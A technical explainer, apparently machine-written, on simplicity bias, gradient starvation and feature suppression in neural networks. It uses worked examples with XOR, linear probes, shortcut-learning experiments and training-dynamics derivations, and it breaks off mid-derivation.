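# Simplicity bias, gradient starvation and feature suppression as causes of lost decodability

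## Features, hidden activations and linear probes

Simplicity bias, gradient starvation and feature suppression are related effects in the training of neural networks. A network often solves its task using one easy property of the input, and represents other, equally useful properties only weakly or not at all. Suppose every circle in a set of training pictures is red and every square is blue. A network can learn to tell the circles from the squares by colour alone and make no mistakes on such pictures, while its internal numbers may contain very little information about shape.

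*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use simple functions of the input even when complex ones predict as well or better. *Gradient starvation* occurs when the learning signal for one property shrinks because the network already classifies the examples correctly using another. *Feature suppression* is the outcome in which a representation carries little or nothing of an informative property because the network uses another instead.

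These effects matter to anyone who studies a network's internal activations to find out what it has learned. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from those activations. Whether a probe's failure means that the network has not learned the property depends on what the probe measures and on how the property came to be missing.

### A network with three input bits

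A *feature* is any property of the input that varies across examples, such as colour, shape or the parity of some bits. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word about as broadly, for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network.

In a small example, the input is three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The easy feature is x₁ itself. The hard feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of x₂ and x₃, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The training set contains only the four inputs on which the two features agree, and the label y is their common value: 000 and 011 have label 0, and 101 and 110 have label 1. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave small networks a larger version of this task in *What shapes feature representations?*, using 32-bit inputs in which half the bits carried a feature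 that a single linear layer can extract and the other half an XOR.

A network consists of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The *hidden activations* are the numbers that the units between input and output compute. For a two-class task, the last unit combines them into a score s and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the label is 1.

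Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For two classes the standard loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any example, so L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. L is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Gradient descent computes how L changes with each weight w and takes a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The derivative of L with respect to the score is p − y, and this factor appears in the update of every weight. Its magnitude is therefore one fiftieth as large when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 as when it gives 0.5.

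### Why a line cannot read the exclusive-or

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. This is trivial for x₁, but a linear classifier cannot compute the XOR of x₂ and x₃, and the four possible cases are enough to prove it. The two rightmost columns show the outputs of a hidden layer with units h₁ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), which Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook.

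| x₂ | x₃ | XOR | What a linear classifier would need | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₃ + b > 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₂ + w₃ + b ≤ 0 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the two middle conditions shows that w₂ + w₃ + 2b must be positive, but adding the first and last shows that it must be zero or negative, so no weights satisfy all four. A linear classifier can still get three of the four rows right, for example by computing "or", but fitting it by cross-entropy on equal numbers of the four cases gives weights that are all zero and a probability of one half for every row. Including x₁ as an input doesn't change this result, as long as x₁ varies independently of the other two bits.

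The task is easy on the hidden activations because h₁ − 2h₂ gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is exactly the XOR. The layer does this by sending 01 and 10 to the same point. This makes x₂ partly unreadable, because we can't tell from h₁ and h₂ which of the two bits was on. Hermann and Lampinen point out that two hidden units can also produce the same outputs by each detecting one of the two mixed cases, which keeps 01 and 10 apart and merges 00 with 11.

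### Fitting a probe and scoring it

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting such a classifier to each layer of a network. The researcher freezes the network, runs examples through it and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits new weights W and a bias b so that softmax(Wh + b) predicts a chosen feature, minimising cross-entropy. (Softmax extends the squeezing function above to more than two classes.) No gradient flows back into the network, so the measurement leaves it unchanged. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local minima in which the probe could get stuck. *Decodability* is how well the probe predicts the feature on held-out examples, compared with chance.

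A probe's score can be misleading if features are correlated in the examples used for probing. On the four training inputs of the three-bit task, XOR always equals x₁, so a probe for XOR could score 100% by reading x₁. The score measures whether XOR can be decoded only when the probe is run on all eight inputs, where the two features vary independently. For this reason, Hermann and Lampinen fitted the probes for their image networks on pictures whose shapes, textures and colours were uncorrelated.

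A probe's score should also be compared with a baseline. The *chance level* is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the activations, which is 50% for a balanced bit and 14.3% for seven equally common shapes. If some values are more common than others, always guessing the most common one is a fairer baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists it among the usual baselines.

The second comparison, the *untrained baseline*, is the score of the same kind of probe on the same architecture with its initial random weights. It is often well above chance. In Alain and Bengio's network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares a network trained to assemble drug-like molecules with an untrained copy of its architecture, on 32,054 molecules. The untrained copy came within 0.036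 of the trained network on every property probed, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules that a chemist could make, but the probe scores barely reflected this difference.

Some of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself rather than from the activations it reads. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), also train the probe on random labels that it can only memorise. They subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real feature and call the difference selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers and had higher selectivity, which is one reason to keep probes linear. However, a linear probe will miss a feature that is encoded only nonlinearly, such as the XOR of raw bits.

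### Five statements about a feature

A feature is *in the input* if the input determines its value, even if no linear classifier can decode it. For example, bits x₂ and x₃ determine their XOR, but a linear classifier can't compute it from them. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, which implies that a layer computed from the previous one can't contain more information about the input than that one did. Decodability still often rises with depth, because the layers discard some information and rearrange the rest into a form that a linear classifier can use. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate of their probes for the object class on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

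*Decodable at a given layer* is a narrower claim, and whether it holds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment on a language-model architecture trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. This is probably because colour is, up to a flip, the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A stone is black if it belongs to the mover and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move.

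*Reliance* is how much the output changes when someone alters the feature or makes it uninformative. Hermann and Lampinen measured it by testing on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, compared reliance on two features. They fed the network an even grid of feature values, measured how closely its decisions followed each feature, and took the difference as a score. They then subtracted the score of an ideal classifier, because some use of both features can be optimal.

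A network may not rely on information that a probe can decode from it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which probes could recover a linguistic property from a trained network even though the property had the same value in every training example and so could not help with the task. A more direct test of reliance is to remove the decoded information and measure the change in performance. If w is the probe's weight vector, replacing the activations h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w deletes their component along w. A large drop in performance is evidence of reliance. No drop is weaker evidence against it because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Probes and interventions can also point to different parts of the network. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking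 in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that spatial reasoning problems could be distinguished from symbolic ones throughout the layers, but interventions had an effect only in a limited part of the network.

A network *can report* a feature if its own output gives the feature's value on request. The three-bit network has only one output, which is trained on y. Even if its hidden layer contained h₁ and h₂, so that a probe scored 100% on XOR, the network could not report the XOR where it differs from y. With a language model, a user can ask about a feature in words.

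Whether the network *could quickly learn to report* the feature is a matter of degree. With h₁ and h₂ in place, a new output needs only the weights 1 and −2 and a bias. Without them, the hidden layer has to change, which may take many more examples and training steps. Description length measures part of this difference, because it reflects the amount of data or the complexity of the rule a probe needs, as well as its accuracy. But it holds the hidden layer fixed, so it doesn't measure what that layer could learn from a little more training.

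### Lost, or never gained

*Lost decodability* means that probe accuracy is lower than it was in the untrained network or earlier in training. *Decodability never gained* means that probe accuracy starts near chance and stays there because training did not build the feature.

A single measurement at the end of training cannot show whether a feature has become less decodable. In Hermann and Lampinen's 32-bit task, before any training, a probe on the last hidden layer read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, and the XOR was not decodable above the 50% chance level. If probe accuracy were 55% for both features after training, it would have fallen by about 20 points for the easy feature and not at all for the XOR. The starting point depends on the network as well as the feature. A wide layer of random ReLU units connected only to x₂ and x₃ would very probably make their XOR decodable without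 any training, and training could then reduce that decodability.

Losing a feature and never gaining it need different explanations. If a probe could read a feature earlier but no longer can, something during training must have overwritten or shrunk it. Training pressure that was too weak or ended too early is enough to explain why a feature was never gained. Both occur, and Hermann and Lampinen found that some features of their images became less decodable than in the untrained baseline.

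### Why correct answers do not require both features

Two more quantities describe a feature before training. *Predictivity* is how often the feature agrees with the training label. In the three-bit training set, it is 1 for both x₁ and the XOR. *Availability* is how easily a given network can extract the feature. Hermann and colleagues raised it by making a feature a larger part of the input and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of random nonlinear transformation. Probing the untrained network gives an estimate of availability with little compute, and by this measure the easy feature in the 32-bit task is far more available than the XOR. The two quantities can be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an availability measure that rose as the feature's correlation with the true label rose.

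Suppose a network's hidden layer passes on only x₁, and the score is s = 10(x₁ − ½). The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.993 on each of the four training inputs, for a loss of 0.007, and a larger multiplier can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A network that computes the XOR and ignores x₁ can do equally well, and so can one that uses both. Cross-entropy depends only on the label and the output probability, so holding both features in the hidden layer does not in itself lower the loss. Held-out data from the same source consists of the same four inputs, so it will not reveal the difference either.

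The remaining inputs, 001, 010, 100 and 111, do expose it, since x₁ and the XOR disagree on them. A probe for the XOR on this network's hidden layer scores 50% on all eight inputs. The network still has 100% accuracy on its own task, because the two features agree on the label there and it needs only one of them.

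## Simplicity bias: which features a network prefers

On the three-bit training set, x₁ and the XOR are equally good predictors. Simplicity bias is the claim that gradient descent will usually settle on x₁ because it is simpler. Paren (2026) points out in *Sometimes less is more* that the field has no agreed definition of "simple", which makes the claim imprecise. Paren expects measures of simplicity to correlate closely except on carefully constructed functions. Much of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from such functions, so it matters which measure a study uses.

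### Measures of "simple"

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. A feature is simpler if a classifier given only that feature needs fewer pieces to reach its best possible accuracy. The count is exact for artificial features but hard to make for natural ones such as the shape of a bird.

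Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, look instead at how many directions of the input a trained network uses. Let P be a projection onto a few directions and P⊥ the projection onto all the rest. If the network depends only on those few, its output on the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ should be about the same as its output on x, for any other input x′. Their definition of simplicity bias also requires that a separate network trained only on P⊥x classify well, which shows that the first network ignored useful information.

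Frequency measures how quickly the output changes as the input varies. *Neural Redshift* (2024) decomposes a network's function into waves and averages their frequencies, weighting each by its coefficient. For binary inputs, the analogous quantity is sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that flipping an input bit changes the output, summed over all input bits. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a related measure based on the relative size of a function's highest-order derivative.

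Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can compute this length for every function, so in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues write the function's outputs as a string and measure how well it compresses. The result depends on the order of the inputs, although *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes the effect as negligible for simple orderings.

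Finally, Hermann and Lampinen's experiments suggest measuring a feature's simplicity by how decodable it is before training, which is the estimate of availability given earlier. By this measure, a feature could be simple for one architecture and not for another.

### Where the measures disagree

Parity extends XOR to more than two bits and equals 1 when the number of ones is odd. A comparison of four functions of seven bits shows that parity is complex when measured by sensitivity but simple when measured by description length.

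| Function of seven bits | Sensitivity | A description |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | "copy bit one" |
| Majority | 2.19 | "are there more ones than zeros?" |
| A random function | 3.5 on average | a list of all 128 outputs |
| Parity | 7 | "is the number of ones odd?" |

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity, twice that of a typical random function. But its description is about as short as that of majority. Parity should therefore be easy for a network biased towards short descriptions, while one biased towards low sensitivity should avoid it. Parities of many bits are known to be hard to learn by gradient descent, which is why Paren uses them as features of controlled difficulty.

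Counting linear pieces and counting the dimensions a network projects its input onto can also give different results about which feature is simpler. Suppose that on one input coordinate all positive examples lie above zero and all negative examples below, while on another the two classes alternate in five bands. The first coordinate has fewer linear pieces, since separating the classes takes one threshold there and four on the banded coordinate. But the two are equally low-dimensional, because a network that uses only one of them depends on a single direction in the input.

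### Linear features against slabs

Shah and colleagues built their datasets from two types of feature. A *linear* feature has values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative examples. In a *k-slab* feature, the classes alternate in k well-separated bands, so a classifier needs k − 1 thresholds. One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combined a five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own.

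To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised some of them by replacing their values in each test example with values drawn at random from the data. This preserves the distribution of those features but breaks their relation to the label. They then measured accuracy and AUC, a score for how well the network ranks positive examples above negative ones. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1.0 to a perfect ranking.

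Randomising the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the other features together left it at 1.0. Together, these results show that the network relied only on the simplest feature. The first result alone would also fit a network that needed several features at once, but that network's AUC would have fallen when the other features were randomised. The pattern was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network 2,000 units wide trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Even the distribution of the network's raw scores hardly changed when the complex features were randomised.

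The networks could learn the slabs. When the researchers removed the simplest feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features.

The same paper introduced an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each picture has a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs had no effect on their scores, while randomising the digits shuffled the scores across the two classes. Yet when GoogLeNet was trained on the photographs alone, it could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

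The output does not depend on the photograph at all, even though the photograph fills half of each picture. These tests measure only the output's invariance, and Shah and colleagues did not probe the hidden layers, which might still distinguish cars from trucks. A later analysis of the same task, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that trained networks do respond to the photographs.

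Shah and colleagues also supported the finding about the output with a different kind of test, in which they searched for one small perturbation that would change a network's answer on most inputs. On the dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slabs, 99.6% of this perturbation was applied to the linear feature. Ensembles of separately trained networks and networks trained to resist such perturbations also ignored the slabs.

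### Proofs for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that the preference arises in a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units. The input has d coordinates. The first is linear, with values ±1, the second is a three-slab feature with values −1, 0 and 1, and the others are random noise. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer and minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. After a constant number of gradient steps, with high probability, every hidden unit has weights of about these sizes:

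- from the linear coordinate, |w| ≈ 2/√k
- from the three-slab coordinate, |w| = O(1/(√(dk) log d))

The weight on the linear coordinate is therefore larger by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithms, and the weight on the slab coordinate stays close to its small initial value. Unlike the randomisation tests, this result concerns the hidden layer. It doesn't show whether a probe would fail, because a probe can amplify a weak signal if the noise is low enough.

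The theorem of Morwani and colleagues covers many more datasets. It requires the features to be independent within each class, and one of them to separate the classes linearly by a large enough margin. There can be any number of other features that separate the classes only nonlinearly. Under some technical conditions, if training an infinitely wide network converges, the trained network depends only on the linear feature. In experiments on real images, including pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, they also found that trained networks depended on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

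Morwani and colleagues prove that the network maximises a margin, defined as the smallest score it gives to the correct side on any example, for weights of a fixed total size. The linear feature gives the largest such score, even though the resulting boundary passes closer to the examples in input space. This helps explain why gradient descent seemed to give up margin for simplicity. Shah and colleagues had argued that a classifier using every feature would keep the examples further from its decision boundary, but that distance is a different margin from the one the network maximises.

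Neither theorem applies if no feature is linear. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, the units that matter line up along a few directions, which depend on the data but not on the network's width. On data arranged like an XOR, a network of any width at first behaves like one with four units. These results describe how the preference appears in the weights, and gradient starvation is one account of the training dynamics that produce it.

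### When the simple feature predicts less well

If two features predict the label equally well, preferring the simpler one does not reduce accuracy on test data from the same source. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature less predictive. They moved 10% of the examples on the linear coordinate into a region around zero where the classes overlap, which limited the accuracy from this coordinate to 95%. The other coordinates were seven-slabs, and each still predicted the label perfectly.

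Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy, and randomising the noisy linear coordinate reduced this to about 50%. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, above the 95% that the linear coordinate allows. The networks had evidently fitted many of the ambiguous training examples individually, without learning the slabs in a way that carried over to new examples.

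Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found something similar in real images. They studied tasks where fine texture matters more than outline, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. They split each image into frequency components, deleted some of them from both the training and test sets, and trained a new network for each level of deletion. Networks trained on complete images got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry background properties such as shading. Deleting those frequencies forced the networks to use finer detail and raised test accuracy by up to 10%. The gain was up to 40% when the researchers added artificial fog to the test images.

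Removing information from the input should not help a classifier that already makes the best use of it, so the improvement is good evidence that low frequencies were displacing better features. The effect depends on the domain. On CIFAR-10, which contains images of everyday objects, the same deletion raised accuracy by only 0.6%.

### Trading predictivity against availability

In these experiments the simple and complex features are of different kinds, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy a network will give up for simplicity. Hermann and colleagues made this trade-off measurable by varying predictivity and availability separately. They generated two numbers for each example, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, which is the feature's predictivity. They multiplied each number by its own amplification factor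 α and its own random direction in 100 dimensions, then added the results to make the input. The core feature's predictivity was fixed at 0.9. The shortcut's predictivity varied up to 0.9, and its amplification ranged from equal to the core feature's to many times larger.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one than an ideal classifier would. With enough amplification, they preferred this shortcut feature even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Adding layers increased the bias, as did passing the core feature through extra nonlinear transformations. Networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) also had a clearly larger bias than networks of the same size with linear units, which were relatively unbiased.

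Their theoretical analysis approximates a very wide network with one hidden layer by a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. It compares the network's sensitivities ζ₁ and ζ₂ to the two features. For a linear network they are equal whatever the amplification. For a ReLU network the difference has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart it puts the two classes, in standard deviations from the midpoint. Predictivity determines μ: a predictivity of 0.9 gives μ = 1.28, 0.85 gives 1.04 and 0.6 gives 0.25. So a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 should outweigh a core feature with predictivity 0.9 once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with predictivity 0.6 needs about five times the amplification.

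These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes that examples vary little within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

Experiments on images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, used the colour of each shape to carry one of the two features, and varied the shapes' areas. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier.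 Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each restored some of the lost accuracy.

Availability explains more than a count of linear pieces could, since the circle and the square need equally simple boundaries. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a feature is more available is that networks prefer it. The experiments with amplification and area avoid this by fixing the manipulation in advance. For the original photographs, the background's greater availability is inferred from the networks' excessive use of it, and the support for that inference comes from the later changes to the background.

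### When more data changes the preferred feature

None of these accounts says how the preference should change with the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive a prediction by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples when they already have the inputs. You could send a predictor p first, at a cost of L(p) bits, and then correct its errors. After subtracting the randomness that no predictor can remove, the expected cost is

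L(p) + N · D(p)

where D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that are needed because p is imperfect. The first term is paid once and the second grows with the data. If the simple predictor has cost L₁ and error D₁, and the complex one has a higher cost L₂ and a lower error D₂, the complex predictor becomes cheaper when

N > (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

For example, if a complex feature costs 900 bits more to describe and saves 0.3 bits per label, the switch comes at 3,000 examples.

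More data therefore removes reliance on a shortcut when the robust feature is the more predictive of the two, but it can also create reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the training data come from several sources, and an intricate clue to each example's source improves the predictions. With little data, the network uses the robust feature because the clue's benefit doesn't justify its complexity. With enough data, it switches to the clue and then fails on data from a new source. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a robust solution.

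The researchers tested both predictions on coloured handwritten digits, with labels that depended on whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. Colour was the easy shortcut. Watermarks in the last column of pixels were the complex feature, since a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use them. The researchers measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one setting and from digit shape to watermarks in the other. Making the colour noisier caused the first switch to happen at a smaller training set size, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

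The correlation is impressive, but its meaning depends on how they measured L(p). They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had learned it. A "simple" predictor here is one the network learns from few examples, which is close to availability. The correlation therefore shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they will use when both are present, not that networks minimise description length in an abstract sense. The theory also considers only predictors that use one feature at a time, whereas the trained networks shifted gradually between features and used a mixture near the switch.

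The compression account also applies to the noisy linear feature, which leaves 10% of the labels to a coin toss and so adds an average of 0.1 bits per example to the description. Under this account, the network should prefer the slabs once the number of examples exceeds ten times the number of extra bits needed to describe them. Shah and colleagues had enough examples to learn the slabs alone, but they did not report how the network's preference changes as the dataset grows. Their result may therefore show only one side of a switch between the two features, or the compression account may be wrong in this case.

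### Parity features in MLPs and transformers

Paren's experiments suggest that the compression formula needs a term for training time, at least for some architectures. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a d-bit string. Longer strings made the feature less available, and flipping some labels made it less predictive. Paren compared multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, with small transformers, the architecture behind language models.

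With a single noiseless feature and 8,000 examples, the MLP reliably learned parities up to d = 16, and ten times as much data extended this to d = 22. For transformers trained for a fixed number of steps, more data eventually lowered test accuracy. At d = 18, it was 75.7% with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000. Training accuracy on the larger set was also near chance, so the transformer had not begun to fit the data. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100%.

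Another dataset combined five easy but weak features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one hard feature that always predicted the label correctly. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost perfectly but generally failed to learn the hard feature once it was ten bits or longer. Giving them new examples at every step consistently improved the MLP, as expected under the compression account, but often made the transformer worse. With noisy labels, the transformers had the advantage instead, because they were more likely to learn the underlying parity, while MLPs tended to memorise the noise. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and learning rates, so the contrast may not be due to architecture alone.

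Peters and colleagues came closer to isolating the bias. They trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean ones. For a typical random function of a few bits, the best predictor of labels from noisy inputs is smoother than the true function. The transformers usually learned this smoother function, so they did well in training but badly on clean inputs. But they might have learned it only because it had a lower loss.

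They therefore constructed a target function for which a much less sensitive function predicts the noisy data about equally well. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the target function, but only if the term's weight was within a narrow range. Since the two functions fitted the data about equally well, the transformers' preference must have come largely from the bias towards low sensitivity. LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, also failed to learn the target function, but they memorised the training data instead.

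Transformers learned parities of a few bits from noisy inputs, despite parity's high sensitivity. Simplicity bias favors a smoother function only when it fits about as well as the alternatives. No smoother function did here, because the best predictor of a parity from noisy bits is the parity itself.

### When the bias helps

The bias is also a leading explanation of why large networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs. 2⁶⁴ functions fit all the training labels, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks with random weights already compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its description length, which offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as they become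 more complex.

To test whether the bias caused good generalisation, they weakened it by increasing the spread of the initial weights in networks with tanh units. These networks still fitted the training data, but did significantly worse on new inputs when the target was simple. On very complex targets, networks did badly with or without the change. Paren's parities show the same benefit. At d = 16 there are 65,536 possible inputs, and both architectures learned the correct rule from 8,000 of them, although memorising those examples would have given an equally low training loss.

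The same preference led the networks of Shah and colleagues to ignore the slabs. It helps when the desired function is simpler than the others that fit the training data, and harms when one of the others is simpler. Which case is more common depends on the type of problem. To investigate this, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced the ReLU with activation functions optimised for each dataset. On image classification, the optimised functions gave little improvement and sometimes resembled smooth versions of the ReLU. On regression tasks and tables of mixed data, they improved accuracy by letting networks learn more complex functions, and they closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets. When images contained several predictive features, the choice of activation function affected which ones the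 networks used.

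## Gradient starvation: how one learned feature removes the signal for others

Gradient starvation is one proposed reason why training stops at the easy feature. Every weight's update contains the factor p − y, so an example changes the weights in proportion to q, the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. All the features in an example share the same q. Once a network confidently recognises a red circle by its colour, q is close to zero for that picture, so the weights that could have responded to its shape hardly change.

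### A worked example with two features

Suppose each example has two numerical features. The large feature is 3 when the label is 1 and −3 when the label is 0. The small feature is 1 when the label is 1 and −1 when the label is 0, so either feature is enough to classify every example. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight that starts at zero, then adds the results. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.3q to the large feature's weight and 0.1q to the small feature's weight. The last column shows the updates in a model trained on the small feature alone.

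| Updates so far | q | Next change, large feature's weight | Next change, small feature's weight | Next change, small feature trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

After 100 updates, the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and the small feature's weight is 0.46. Setting the large feature to zero would then lower the probability to 61%. Training on the small feature alone for the same number of updates gives a weight of 2.2 and a probability of 90%. The large feature slowed the growth of the small feature's weight but never reduced it. Because the large feature contributed nine tenths of every score, it shrank the error that drives the growth of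 both weights.

The updates never stop completely. The score keeps rising roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, and the small feature's weight stays at a third of the large one's. The small feature alone would eventually give a probability of 99%, but only after about 10²⁰ updates.

A hidden layer can make the imbalance much greater. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" and derived how a hidden unit's contribution to the score, u, grows when its input has size a. In the simplest case,

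u′ = 2a · u · q

where the prime means the rate of change over training time. The factor u appears because the gradient of a unit's input weight is proportional to its output weight, and vice versa. A unit that contributes little therefore also learns slowly.

Now suppose the large and small features each have their own hidden unit, and each contributes 0.01 to the score at first. The logarithm of u grows in proportion to a, which is three times as big for the large feature. By the time the network reaches a probability of 99%, the large feature's contribution has grown about 450-fold. The small feature's contribution has grown by only the cube root of that factor, or less than eightfold, to 0.08. On its own, a score of 0.08 gives a probability of 52%.

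### A common feature and a rare one

A network can also learn one feature faster than another because it is more frequent. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a class in which every example contains a common feature and a fraction λ also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the rare feature perfectly identifies the class whenever it appears. Their proof assumes that inputs from the same class point in similar directions, that inputs from different classes do not, and that each hidden unit starts out responding to only one class. They acknowledge that the assumption about the inputs is very strong.

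Take a hidden unit that responds to this class. Let z be its output weight, and let α and β be its input weights along the common and rare features, each scaled to length one. The weights grow as follows:

α′ = λz / (1 + exp(z(α + β))) + (1 − λ)z / (1 + exp(zα))

β′ = λz / (1 + exp(z(α + β)))

An example with both features has the score z(α + β), and an example with only the common one has the score zα, so each term contains the q of one type of example. The common feature gets a signal from all the examples, but the rare feature gets one only from the fraction λ that have it, and on those examples the common feature has already raised the score.

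Because z and β are positive, examples with only the common feature have lower scores and a larger q. Replacing their q with the smaller value for examples with both features gives

α′ ≥ z / (1 + exp(z(α + β))) = β′/λ

So β grows at most λ times as fast as α, and if it starts no larger than λα, it never overtakes λα. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The last examples to reach this level are those with only the common feature, and at that moment zα = log((1 − δ)/δ). An example with only the rare feature has the score zβ, which is at most λ times as large. The network therefore gives it a probability of at most

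1 / (1 + exp(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

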